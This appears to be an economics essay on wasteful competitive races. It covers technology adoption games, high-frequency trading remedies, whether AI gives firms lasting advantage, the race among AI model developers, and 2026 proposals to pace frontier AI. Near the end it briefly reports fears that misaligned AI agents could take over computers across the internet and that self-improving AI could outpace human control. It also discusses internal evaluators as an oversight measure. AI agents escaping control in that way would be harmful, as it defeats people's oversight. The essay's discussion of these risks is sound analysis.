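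Suppose the technology now has a one-time price that starts at $2,000 and falls by 10 per cent a year, and the interest rate is also 10 per cent. Waiting a year then saves a firm about 20 per cent of the price. The second firm to adopt gains $160 a year by catching up, so it waits 9.2 years, until the price has dropped to $800. A firm that was sure of being first would gain $176 a year and would wait 8.2 years, until the price reached $880.

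If the firms had to fix their dates in advance, they would adopt at those two times and the leader would earn more. Otherwise, the firm that expects to be second does better by adopting just before its rival, which can then move earlier still. This stops only at 1.5 years, when the technology costs $1,720 and leading is worth no more than following.

The table shows what each firm's future profits are worth today, after paying for the technology.

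| | First firm adopts after | Second firm adopts after | Value to the first | Value to the second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither ever adopts | – | – | $4,000 | $4,000 |
| Dates fixed in advance | 8.2 years | 9.2 years | $4,019 | $3,986 |
| Race to be first | 1.5 years | 9.2 years | $3,666 | $3,666 |
| Both wait for each other | 15.6 years | 15.6 years | $4,088 | $4,088 |

The winner of the race has the technology to itself for more than seven years and still ends up worse off than if neither firm had ever adopted. Customers gain because they get a lower price 6.7 years sooner than if the firms had fixed their adoption dates. But the present value of that gain is $344, about half of the $672 that the race costs the two firms.

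The last row of the table shows the exception that Fudenberg and Tirole found. If a firm gains little by going first, both can wait and adopt together at the date that suits them best. In this example, a firm that adopted before the other would get at most $4,019, less than the $4,088 it would get by waiting. Waiting and racing are therefore both equilibria, and the outcome depends on what each firm expects of the other. If a lone adopter earned more than about $636 a year instead of $576, waiting would no longer be an equilibrium. Fudenberg and Tirole also found that the race need not equalise profits when there are more than two firms.

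Hoppe describes research by Kenneth Hendricks in which the first mover also keeps some profit when firms are unsure how innovative their rivals are. Uncertainty about the technology may instead favor the second mover. If the first adopter reveals whether the technology works, each firm would rather let the other take the risk. In Hoppe's own model, a slightly less promising technology can increase both firms' profits because they stop racing to adopt it and wait instead.

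Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues show in *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* that a firm with even a very small head start in a patent race may drive out its rivals if they have no way to leap ahead of it. A rival that can only follow has no reason to keep spending. If one good discovery might put it ahead, the contest stays open and the leader has to keep spending too.

The evidence Hoppe reviews suggests that being first often brings little lasting profit. Peter Golder and Gerard Tellis studied 50 markets and found that later entrants did better on average, while almost half of the pioneers failed. Earlier studies had tended to leave out the pioneers that disappeared, which made going first look safer than it was. There is also some evidence that firms race to adopt. When American newspapers were buying offset presses in the 1960s, a paper was less likely to buy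 one if its only local rival had closed, as we would expect if papers hurried partly out of fear of their rivals.

### What Illinois banks learned from competing

A race may make a firm better at competing even if it earns the firm nothing extra. In 1996 William Barnett and Morten Hansen tested this idea on banks in Illinois. They reasoned that a bank under pressure looks for better ways to work, and what it learns makes it a stronger competitor. Its rivals then have to improve, which puts the first bank under pressure again.

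Barnett and Hansen estimated how a bank's history of competition affected its risk of failure. Recent competition made a bank more likely to survive, but competition in the more distant past made it more likely to fail, apparently because the bank had become good at things that no longer mattered. Banks that had faced many different generations of rivals were also more likely to fail, since a lesson learned from one group may be wrong for the next. Because rivals were learning too, a bank had to keep improving just to hold its chances of survival steady.

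Selection could explain part of this. Weak banks fail, so those that have survived a lot of competition may have been stronger from the start. But selection alone would not easily explain why old experience did harm, since banks that survived earlier competition should also have been strong.

The study measured survival, not profit, so its results are consistent with a race in which nobody gets richer. They suggest that a firm sheltered from the race is less likely to survive if competition arrives later. Barnett finds in *The Red Queen among Organizations* that survivors become stronger only in the kind of market where they competed, although their managers often expect the experience to help elsewhere.

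### The dispute over AI

In *Why AI Will Not Provide Sustainable Competitive Advantage* (MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East), David Wingate, Barclay Burns and Jay Barney argue that AI cannot give any company a lasting advantage. They apply a standard test from business strategy, under which an advantage lasts only if it is valuable, unique to one company and hard for others to imitate. They accept that AI is valuable but think it is neither unique to one company nor hard to imitate.

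Wingate and his co-authors go through the usual reasons for thinking that AI can give a company a lasting advantage. Rich companies can train larger models, but small ones that almost anyone can run keep catching up. Researchers publish their best methods, engineers change jobs often, and universities are training more of them. Wingate and his co-authors regard private data as the strongest defence, but they expect general models to need less and less of it. In the University of Utah's *Don't look to AI for a competitive advantage*, Barney gives the example of companies asking a chatbot for seven new toothbrush ideas and all getting much the same list.

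They call the remaining source of advantage residual heterogeneity, meaning the things a company can do beyond what is available to everyone. In their example, several start-ups sell AI therapists built on the same few models. The products perform about equally well, so the lasting winner is the company with the best way of reaching patients.

This argument works well for an AI tool that a company simply subscribes to, but it is weaker where AI makes something else more valuable. In the example with unequal data, both firms paid the same fee for the same technology, and one still ended up $264 ahead. Wingate and his co-authors could credit the data rather than the technology, but the data earned the firm nothing extra until the technology arrived. The real disagreement is over how long rivals would take to build similar data.

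The article also assumes that human creativity will stay scarce because AI is poor at going beyond its training data. That was a judgement about AI's abilities at the time. If AI gets good at creative work, the same reasoning implies that everyone will have access to it and creativity will stop setting companies apart.

McKinsey, which sells advice on adopting AI, disagrees. Its analysis of banks found that leaders did not pull further ahead of laggards when mobile apps spread between 2018 and 2022, because apps are easy to copy. The gap widened when banks built digital tools and AI into everything a customer does with the bank, which is harder to imitate. Both sides agree that the tool alone gives little advantage. They differ on whether to credit the gains from skilful use to AI, as McKinsey does, or to the skill, as Wingate and his co-authors do.

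Whether private data protects large companies may depend on which part of AI improves. *Will AI Intensify or Weaken Market Competition?* (Firooz, Leduc and Liu, 2026) cites research by Roxana Mihet and colleagues on two such improvements. Cheaper computing, such as Amazon's cloud service, favoured large firms that already had plenty of data to process. Better methods for handling raw data, including those behind language models, helped smaller firms more.

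### Large firms and the spread of AI

Firooz and colleagues studied whether AI helps large firms dominate their industries. They measured AI use by the share of an industry's job advertisements that included AI skills, and compared growth in that share with changes among publicly traded American companies. The table shows the industry differences associated with growth in that share that was one standard deviation higher.

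| | 2010–2018 | 2019–2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Largest firm's share of sales | 8 percentage points higher | No clear difference |
| Average markup | 5% higher | 4% higher |

Before 2019, greater use of AI was associated with greater dominance by the largest firm. After 2019 that association disappeared, although AI hiring was growing faster than before. Markups, the gap between prices and production costs, rose with AI use in both periods.

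In their model, the change results from a fixed cost of adoption. At first, only the largest firms find AI worth that cost. When AI gets better or cheaper, they use more of it and expand, which raises concentration. But the same improvement also leads smaller firms to adopt AI and win back some of the market. The second effect becomes larger than the first once about 15 per cent of firms use AI. This pattern remains when firms can improve AI with their own data, even though large firms have more of it.

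Firooz and colleagues expect concentration to fall as AI spreads further, because an official American survey puts adoption at about 18 per cent of businesses, past the turning point of about 15 per cent. But their calibrated model slightly understates adoption, at 15.2 per cent, which is almost exactly at that turning point. Other surveys count many more firms as users, so the threshold means little without a matching definition of adoption. The correlations also cover fewer than 90 industries in each period and do not show that AI caused the changes.

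The rise in markups is the better evidence that some adopters keep part of the gain, but higher markups don't always mean higher profits. Firooz and colleagues compared sales with the direct cost of the goods sold, which usually excludes research and administrative spending. A firm that spent heavily on AI engineers to lower its production costs could therefore have a higher markup without earning more profit.

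### Adoption without much visible profit

Most companies may have little gain to compete away yet. Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) surveyed almost 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia for *Firm Data on AI*. About 70 per cent of their firms used AI, but the executives themselves used it for an average of only an hour and a half a week. In a revised version of the study, according to People Matters, 89 per cent of firms reported no measurable effect on labour productivity over the previous three years.

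Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce*, report similar findings from a survey of 734 executives. Adoption was widespread but shallow, and mostly meant paying for subscriptions. The executives perceived some rise in productivity, which they attributed more to new products and stronger demand than to lower costs. Measured gains were smaller than perceived gains.

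Studies that compare firms find clearer effects on productivity than on profit. *AI adoption, productivity and employment*, by Aldasoro, Gambacorta and colleagues, uses data on more than 12,000 firms in Europe and the United States. Because firms that are already productive may adopt AI sooner, the researchers predicted each European firm's adoption from that of similar American firms. They estimate that AI raised output per worker by 4 per cent without reducing employment.

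The increase in output per worker is attributed to capital deepening, meaning each worker had more equipment or software to work with. Firms have to pay for that capital, so output per worker can rise without any increase in profit, even if rivals never cut their prices.

*AI Innovation and Firm Performance in the Medical Device Industry* (2026) linked joint AI research to new AI devices, and those devices to higher labour productivity, both across all firms and among small ones. It found weaker evidence of higher profit margins at large, established firms, and no good evidence of them at small ones. The small firms' results are what one would expect if competition or powerful buyers took the benefit. However, the firms studied sell AI products, so they may differ from companies that only use AI in their offices.

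The largest reported differences in profit come from *AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms* (2026), which graded large American companies on how extensively they had adopted AI between 2016 and 2025. Outside the technology industry, compared with companies that had little or no AI, those in the early stages had profit margins 2 to 3 percentage points lower, and the most advanced had margins 12.6 points higher. This resembles a J-curve, in which firms pay for new systems and training first and earn the returns later.

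A gap of 12.6 points is too large to credit to AI without more evidence. Very profitable companies can afford to go further with AI, and those with the most to gain have the most reason to do so, as the study acknowledges. Some of the gap may also come from business taken from other firms. The link was weaker among technology companies, perhaps because they compete harder with one another or spend more on AI.

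### Three reasons for a missing profit

When a study finds no effect of AI on profit, competition may have passed the gain to customers, as probably happened with computers in the early 1990s. Firms may also have barely begun to use AI, or the data may be too rough to show a real gain. These explanations imply different changes in productivity and prices.

| Explanation | Productivity | Prices, allowing for quality | Profits |
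|---|---|---|---|
| Competition | Already higher | Falling | Higher only where rivals are few or cannot copy |
| Slow implementation | Little change so far | Little change so far | Low at first, then higher among heavy users |
| Poor measurement | Higher in more exact data | Depends on the market | Higher in more exact data |

The effect of AI adoption on profits is hard to measure because it is likely to be small. Suppose wages make up 30 per cent of a firm's sales and AI lets the firm produce the same output with 4 per cent less labour. That saves 1.2 per cent of sales. If half of the saving goes to customers, the profit margin rises by 0.6 percentage points, which a study could easily miss because many other things affect profits. Counting firms with only a few chatbot subscriptions as adopters would make the effect even harder to detect.

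To tell the explanations apart, researchers would need to follow the same firms for years and record how much they spend on AI, what they use it for, how much they produce and what they charge. Price data matter most, and few of these studies have them. It would also help to compare whole markets where AI became available at different times, not just adopters with their rivals.

On present evidence, slow implementation best explains why the typical firm has no advantage. If 89 per cent of firms see no change in productivity, there has been little gain for competition to erode. Competition is a more convincing explanation where a gain appeared and then shrank, as it did for hedge funds that used machine learning.

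### The race among AI developers

Competition moves much faster among the companies that make AI models than among the companies that use them. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (Zhang, Zhang and Xu, 2026) measures how quickly a model loses its place in the market, using data from OpenRouter, a marketplace where software companies buy access to models from nearly every developer. Buyers there can switch models by changing one line of text.

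The study follows individual model versions from February 2024 to October 2026. A version's abilities stay fixed after release, and developers rarely change its price. Yet a frontier version, one in the most capable tenth on sale at its release, typically lost half its revenue share within twelve weeks of its launch period.

Over their first year, frontier versions lost about 2.56 log points of market share to other products, which left them with about 7.7 per cent (e^(−2.56)) of their original share. Newer models from rival developers accounted for about four-fifths of the loss in log points. The developer's own newer models accounted for 10 to 14 per cent, or about a third if customers tend to stay with the same developer.

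Zhang and colleagues can predict this rate from three numbers. The yearly loss in log points is

θ(1 − s)g

where θ measures how strongly customers respond to a model's ability, s is the version's market share and g is how fast rivals improve. With θ at 2.74, s at 0.016 and g at 1.03, the formula gives 2.78, close to the measured 2.56. A developer with 27 per cent of the market that stopped releasing models would lose about 87 per cent of its share in a year. If every developer of closed models stopped at once, each would still lose about 41 per cent to models that anyone can download.

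These are shares of a fast-growing market. OpenRouter's paid revenue rose about twelvefold during a typical frontier version's first year, so the version's dollar revenue fell by only about 8 per cent. If the market had grown only as fast as the largest developers' total revenue, the fall would have been 67 to 78 per cent.

How long a version keeps its share of use also depends on the task. In programming, a frontier version's share halved in about nine weeks. In role-play, this took about seven months, and in translation the share did not measurably decline. OpenRouter's customers can switch unusually easily, and Zhang and colleagues expect large companies with negotiated contracts to switch more slowly.

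Developers keep their advantages for longer than their models do. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet had more than 80 per cent of paid revenue on OpenRouter in early 2025, but four weeks after Anthropic released a newer version, it had only about a quarter of that share left. Developers carry much of what they learn from one model, including data and methods, into the next. When a release puts a developer ahead of its main rivals, the lead shrinks by about 40 to 50 per cent a year, much more slowly than a single version's share does.

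That may be enough to keep a leading developer in business, but the race may still be unprofitable. At a 60 per cent profit margin, a version that cost $1 billion to train would need to bring in revenue at a rate of around $3 billion a year within a month of its launch just to repay that cost. Zhang and colleagues also looked at 2025 figures for two developers, both of which seem to have made a surplus on their models if those models lose value as slowly as ordinary software. If the models lose value at rates closer to the study's own, the surplus disappears, unless OpenAI's spending on serving non-paying users is left out.

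### Why the race may still be too slow for customers

Zhang and colleagues conclude that developers invest too little in better models, even though all this looks like wasteful duplication. When a developer decides how much to improve a model, it ignores both the profit that rivals lose to business stealing and the benefit that customers get without paying for it. Developers invest too little because the customers' benefit is larger than the rivals' lost profit. If the lost profit were larger, they would invest too much.

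With standard assumptions about demand and pricing, the ratio of lost profit to unpaid benefit is

(1 − s₀ − s)/(1 − s)

where s is the developer's market share and s₀ is the share of the alternatives outside the paid market, such as free and open models. With s at 0.27 and s₀ at 0.19, the ratio is 0.74. For every $100 of benefit that customers get without paying, rivals lose $74 in profit, so society gains $26 more from the improvement than the developer does. The difference comes from customers who switch from the outside alternatives, because they gain from the better model and no paid rival loses their business.

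A trader who buys a faster cable gives customers almost nothing new, but a better AI model is useful to the people who buy it. In the OpenRouter data, the quality-adjusted price of using AI models fell by about 71 per cent a year, almost entirely because new models offered more for the money. Customers can therefore gain a great deal from competition that leaves developers struggling to hold their positions.

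The result measures what one developer's improvement is worth if rivals keep their strategies fixed, so it leaves out any extra spending that the improvement provokes. Zhang and colleagues partly address this with a simulation in which developers react to one another's releases. In the simulation, someone choosing for society would still release models more often than competing developers do, and a cartel would release them less often. But the results are clear only for some release costs.

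The margin could also shrink. The ratio rose from 0.64 to 0.79 after May 2025 as the outside alternatives lost ground, and it would reach 1 if they disappeared. Estimates that use observed profit margins range from 0.15 to 0.89, all below 1, but none comes from an experiment with prices. The calculation counts only developers' profits, customers' benefits and computing costs. If faster development increased safety risks or put people out of work, the best pace for society could be slower than the best pace for customers.

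## Ways to slow or end a race

Slowing a race can do harm when customers benefit from it, as they seem to in the race among AI developers. The case for acting is stronger when rivals spend money competing for a fixed prize. A remedy can change the rules of the contest, raise the price of adopting the technology, or limit firms' freedom to adopt it.

### Trading in batches

Fast traders race because exchanges handle orders one at a time. *The Case for Frequent Batch Auctions* (Budish, 2023) proposes that exchanges instead collect orders over a short interval and then execute them together in an auction at a single price.

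Suppose an exchange holds an auction every 100 milliseconds. A market maker is offering 1,000 shares at $50.01 when news raises their value to $50.10, and one trader sees the news 5 microseconds before another. On an ordinary exchange, the faster trader buys the shares at $50.01 and makes $90. With batch auctions, both traders' orders usually go into the same auction, and the market maker usually has time to cancel its offer first.

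If the market maker is too slow to cancel, both traders bid for the same 1,000 shares and the higher bid wins. A bid of $50.05 loses to one of $50.06, so they push the price up to about $50.10. The market maker then gets a fair price even though its offer was out of date.

Speed still helps if news arrives so late in the interval that only the faster trader can react. If news is equally likely to arrive at any moment, the chance of this is the speed gap divided by the interval's length, which here is 5 microseconds out of 100,000, or one in 20,000. Even then, several equally fast traders would have to bid against one another. A longer interval makes speed matter less but keeps investors waiting, and Budish regards the best length as an open question.

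Aquilina and colleagues estimated that removing latency arbitrage would cut the cost of liquidity, which is what investors pay to trade immediately, by 17 per cent. Budish gives a range of 17 to 33 per cent. The London exchange never switched to trading in batches, so both figures are estimates of what races cost rather than measured savings.

Exchanges that switched between the two systems provide only a rough test. Amihud, Mendelson and Lauterbach (1997), in *Market Microstructure and Securities Values*, studied shares in Tel Aviv that moved from a single daily auction to repeated trading. The shares became easier to trade and their prices rose by about 5 per cent. This suggests that investors dislike waiting a day, but it is little evidence of how they feel about waiting a tenth of a second. Taiwan's stock exchange is a closer comparison, because it held auctions every few seconds before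 moving to continuous trading in March 2020. But the start of the pandemic had thrown markets into turmoil, so simply comparing trading costs before and after the switch would be misleading.

### Delaying orders

A speed bump is a short delay that an exchange adds to orders. If it delayed every message equally, the same trader would still be first, so a useful speed bump has to favour someone, usually the market maker.

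The American exchange IEX delays incoming orders by 350 microseconds but immediately updates certain resting orders whose prices follow the wider market. A sniper's order therefore arrives after the price has changed. In London, races were usually won by only 5 to 10 microseconds, so this delay is long enough to matter. Other designs delay orders that would trade against a quote but let the quote's owner cancel it immediately. Aquilina and colleagues list proposals for speed bumps from five exchanges between 2015 and 2019, and report that regulators do not broadly agree on what to do about fast trading.

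A delay that applies to only one side can also hurt ordinary investors. When part of a large order trades on one exchange, market makers on another may see it and cancel their quotes before the rest arrives. The Canadian exchange TSX Alpha introduced a delay of this kind in 2015, and researchers disagree about its effects. *The Value of a Millisecond* (Chen, Foley and colleagues, 2017) found that trading became more costly on other Canadian exchanges. *Speed Segmentation on Exchanges* (Anderson, Andrews and colleagues, 2018) found no effect on market-wide trading costs. Alpha changed its fees at the same time, so the delay's effect is hard to isolate.

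### Why exchanges may keep selling speed

Batch auctions could help investors without being profitable for exchanges, a problem Budish studied with Robin Lee and John Shim in *A Theory of Stock Exchange Competition and Innovation*. American exchanges compete so hard for trades that they charge each side only about $0.0001 a share. They also earn more than $1 billion a year selling the technology that traders need to be fast.

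In the model, an exchange that adopted batch auctions alone would win business from the others and make a profit. But its rivals could easily copy the design. Once several exchanges offered batch auctions, competition would drive their fees to zero and traders would stop paying exchanges for speed.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that two exchanges each earn $100 million a year from selling speed. If one switched, it would earn $150 million a year until the other copied it, and then both would earn nothing. At an interest rate of 10 per cent, $100 million a year for ever is worth $1.1 billion today, counting this year's payment. An exchange would therefore gain from switching only if it expected the other not to copy it for at least twelve years.

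The exchanges can keep the old system this way without any agreement. They face a repeated prisoner's dilemma, and each holds back because it expects the other to respond. Their restraint protects their profits while traders and investors continue to pay for the speed race. Budish, Lee and Shim show only that this outcome is possible. Budish thinks a government mandate would certainly work, but that a smaller push might be enough if it persuaded one exchange to go first.

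Slowing or ending the race is also politically difficult. The race costs each investor very little, but a small number of firms compete for billions of dollars a year and so have a strong reason to defend the current system.

### Taxing speed

A tax makes it more expensive to compete without changing the rules. In the earlier trading example, speed cost each trader $100 a day, and nine traders bought it because the races were worth $900 a day. If the government charged each fast trader another $80 a day, only five could cover their costs.

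| Per day | No remedy | Tax of $80 per fast trader | Batch auctions that end sniping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast traders | 9 | 5 | 0 |
| Spending on speed | $900 | $500 | $0 |
| Tax revenue | $0 | $400 | $0 |
| Paid by investors through the spread | $900 | $900 | $0 |

The tax turns $400 of wasteful spending into public revenue. But investors still pay $900, because the spread depends on how often prices jump, not on how many traders are racing.

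Batch auctions look better in this example partly because it assumes that speed has no benefit. In *Equilibrium Fast Trading*, Biais, Foucault and Moinas (2015) assume instead that a fast connection helps an institution find the best offer when a share trades on many exchanges. The connection also lets the institution learn news before slower traders, who lose by trading with it. Institutions ignore those losses when they decide whether to buy speed, so too many of them buy it.

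In this model, banning fast trading altogether is worse than having one market that admits fast traders and another that excludes them. The best outcome is a single market with a tax on investment in speed. Like the automation tax, this tax requires the government to estimate the harm firms do to others. It would have to cover engineers and software as well as cables, or traders would spend more on whatever the government left untaxed.

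A tax on the technology can reduce society's gain when competition passes that gain to customers. In the earlier example of two firms that choose how much to produce, the technology costs $120 and society gains $96 when both firms buy it. With a $50 tax, only one firm would buy it and society would gain $62, including the tax revenue. With a $60 tax, neither firm would buy it and society would gain nothing.

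### The ban on broadcast cigarette advertising

In January 1971 the United States banned cigarette advertising on television and radio. If cigarette advertising mostly moves smokers from one brand to another, the companies were competing for shares of a fixed market, and the ban should have saved them money.

Qi (2013) reports in *The Impact of Advertising Regulation on Industry* that cigarette companies' advertising spending fell sharply after the US banned cigarette advertising on TV and radio in 1971, but exceeded its old level within five years. The companies could still compete in magazines and on billboards. Qi attributes the delay in recovery to the time they needed to learn to use these other media well.

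Cigarette companies seem to have become more profitable after the TV advertising ban, but researchers disagree about why. Mitchell and Mulherin (1988), in *Finessing the Political System*, conclude that the ban benefited the industry. Eckard (1991), in *Competition and the Cigarette TV Advertising Ban*, argues that it weakened competition because small companies and new brands lost an effective way to reach smokers. If Eckard is right, some of the extra profit came from customers and would-be competitors rather than from lower advertising spending.

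The ban also removed most of the anti-smoking messages on television. Since 1967, broadcasters that carried cigarette advertisements had been required to air these warnings too. Hamilton (1972), in *The Demand for Cigarettes*, estimated that the warnings had reduced smoking by more than the advertisements had increased it. Companies may therefore have gained from lower spending, weaker competition and fewer warnings, all at about the same time.

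In 1969 the companies told Congress they would withdraw their broadcast advertising together if it protected them from antitrust (competition) law. They needed that protection because an agreement between rivals to compete less is often illegal.

### When restraint harms customers

Whether customers need protection from such an agreement depends on who gained from the race. The next table shows what would happen in the earlier examples if the firms agreed to hold back.

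| Race | Effect on the firms | Effect on others |
|---|---|---|
| Two firms adopt a cost-cutting technology | Gain $72 | Customers lose $168 |
| Two firms target prices at individual customers | Gain $8 million | Customers lose $8 million |
| Nine traders buy speed | Save $900 a day | Investors pay the same spread |
| Seven firms automate 65% of tasks instead of 35% | Gain $31.5 million | Workers gain $147 million, but other customers pay about 6% more |

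The agreements in the first two rows are like ordinary cartels. The fast traders' agreement would save real resources, though the traders would keep all the savings. The agreement on automation could help both owners and workers, but at other customers' expense.

American courts are reluctant to accept a good cause as a defence for agreements between rivals to limit competition. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against the National Society of Professional Engineers, which had stopped its members from bidding against one another on price. The society argued that price competition would lead to unsafe buildings. The Court replied that the law is based on the assumption that competition is beneficial, so rivals can't defend an agreement by arguing that competition is dangerous.

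### Proposals to pace AI development

*Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement signed by 1,171 employees of leading AI companies, warned that AI might soon automate much of AI research, and that progress could then become too fast for people to understand or control the results. The signatories wrote that competition makes it hard for any company or country to slow down alone. They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop ways of controlling the pace of AI development, but did not call for an immediate slowdown.

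In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) and called for companies to slow the improvement of their models. He proposed that companies give outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have, that AI companies in democracies agree on common standards and limits, and that governments seek agreement with authoritarian states. Anthropic committed to the first of these steps. Amodei wrote that some coordination between companies would need government support for legal reasons.

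According to *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026), Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the company would not wait for an antitrust exemption. OpenAI's policy chief then confirmed that it had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. On 18 September, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google, alleging an illegal agreement to improve competing products more slowly. Their complaint relies almost entirely on public statements and does not allege that the safety concerns are fake.

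AI companies also asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. The administration's term "moat-digging" suggests that the companies want protection from competitors. Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request a ruse in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*.

Most of the antitrust experts whom the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, consulted for *AI & Antitrust* (2026) also opposed an exemption. The most common view was that existing law can handle genuine cooperation on safety, but guidance from the authorities would help. For example, the Justice Department could review a particular plan before companies acted on it. One expert pointed to a long history of industries using safety to justify standards that reduce competition. Another thought the ruling against the engineers might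 prevent the authorities from weighing safety against lost competition.

Slower development would probably harm customers by slowing the rapid fall in the quality-adjusted price of using AI models. The main argument for pacing is that it could prevent harm to the wider public. Amodei fears, for instance, that a large group of misaligned AI agents could take over computers across the internet. If such risks are large enough, they could justify a slowdown despite the harm to customers, but an antitrust court is poorly placed to judge whether they do.

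### A waiting period for new models

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) outlines a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators inside companies, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and broader control of the pace. Amodei still opposes stopping or pausing development, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

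A speed limit would make an AI company wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Without it, the time between generations could become very short if each new model speeds up work on its successor. If every generation needs help from the one before, a 90-day wait would allow at most about four generations a year, and a 60-day wait about six, however fast the research became.

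Anthropic adopted a 14-day wait, which by the same calculation would allow 26. BNN Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving* (2026) presents the gap between 14 days and the recommended 60 to 90 as a sign of pressure from investors and rivals. The two-firm adoption game would predict this, because a company that waits alone bears all the harm of falling behind. Amodei says the wait may get longer.

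Anthropic also delayed the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks, until January. *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) quotes the essay, in which Amodei calls the delay "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The delay shows that some restraint is possible without an agreement, but not that a company could hold back for long while its rivals continued.

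Amodei believes that competition can also spread good practice. When recruits say they chose Anthropic because of a particular safety measure, other companies become more interested in adopting it. Mowshowitz (2026) replies in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic also encourages its rivals to race towards more powerful AI, and that its safety standards are still far too low.

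### Whether the rules would protect the leaders

Critics often accuse AI companies that ask for regulation of seeking regulatory capture, in which an industry shapes the rules to suit itself. Anthropic has an obvious interest in how AI is regulated. Karpf notes in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei called for a slowdown.

The risk that safety rules favour large companies depends on whom the rules cover. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) reports that in October the investor and White House adviser David Sacks criticised a safety bill that he said Anthropic had written. The bill would cover models trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations. Sacks thought some of its ideas could be reasonable for the largest developers, but warned that it would eventually cover much smaller companies. A fixed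 threshold does cover more companies as computing gets cheaper, and large companies can more easily bear the cost of audits and risk assessments.

The waiting period is harder to explain as protection for the leader. If it applied only to models that advance the frontier, it would restrict the company in front and give others time to catch up. It could still protect the leading companies as a group if each worried less about being overtaken by the others. Exempting smaller developers until their models posed similar dangers would reduce this risk.

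### Who would enforce it

Before a rule could slow a race, someone would have to define it. *Putting Pacing Into Practice* (Leicht, 2026) argues that nobody yet knows what pacing AI development means or how it would work. For a waiting period, regulators would have to decide when a model is much stronger than the last one, and whether a model that checks code or suggests experiments is helping to build the next one.

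They would then have to detect violations. A company's rivals can see when it releases a model but not how it uses that model internally. Evaluators inside the company could find out, which is why Amodei regards them as the key to verifying any commitment. Anthropic has begun working with such evaluators, and the White House has recommended similar steps to the rest of the industry.

Evaluators can report a violation but can't punish it. Amodei compares them to the supervisors regulators place inside banks. Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, answers that bank supervisors are effective because the government can impose serious penalties. Reliable reports might be enough if each company would slow down as long as it knew the others were doing so, but a voluntary agreement would also need penalties if each company would gain by speeding up whatever the others did.

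Congress could provide them, but American legislation on AI has largely stalled. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) reports that this may change when Democrats take control of both houses in January 2027, although a bill might face opposition from the White House. Amodei wants federal rules to set a minimum that states can exceed in most areas. Companies would also remain liable for harm their carelessness caused, even if they followed the rules. Lawsuits could therefore add to the pressure, though usually only after the harm occurred.

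An American law to slow AI development would leave foreign developers free to continue. Amodei proposes coordinating with China while keeping export controls that help preserve America's lead, but acknowledges that compliance would be hard to verify. The leading companies can also achieve only so much by themselves, because if they stopped releasing new models, many customers would switch to ones that anyone can download.
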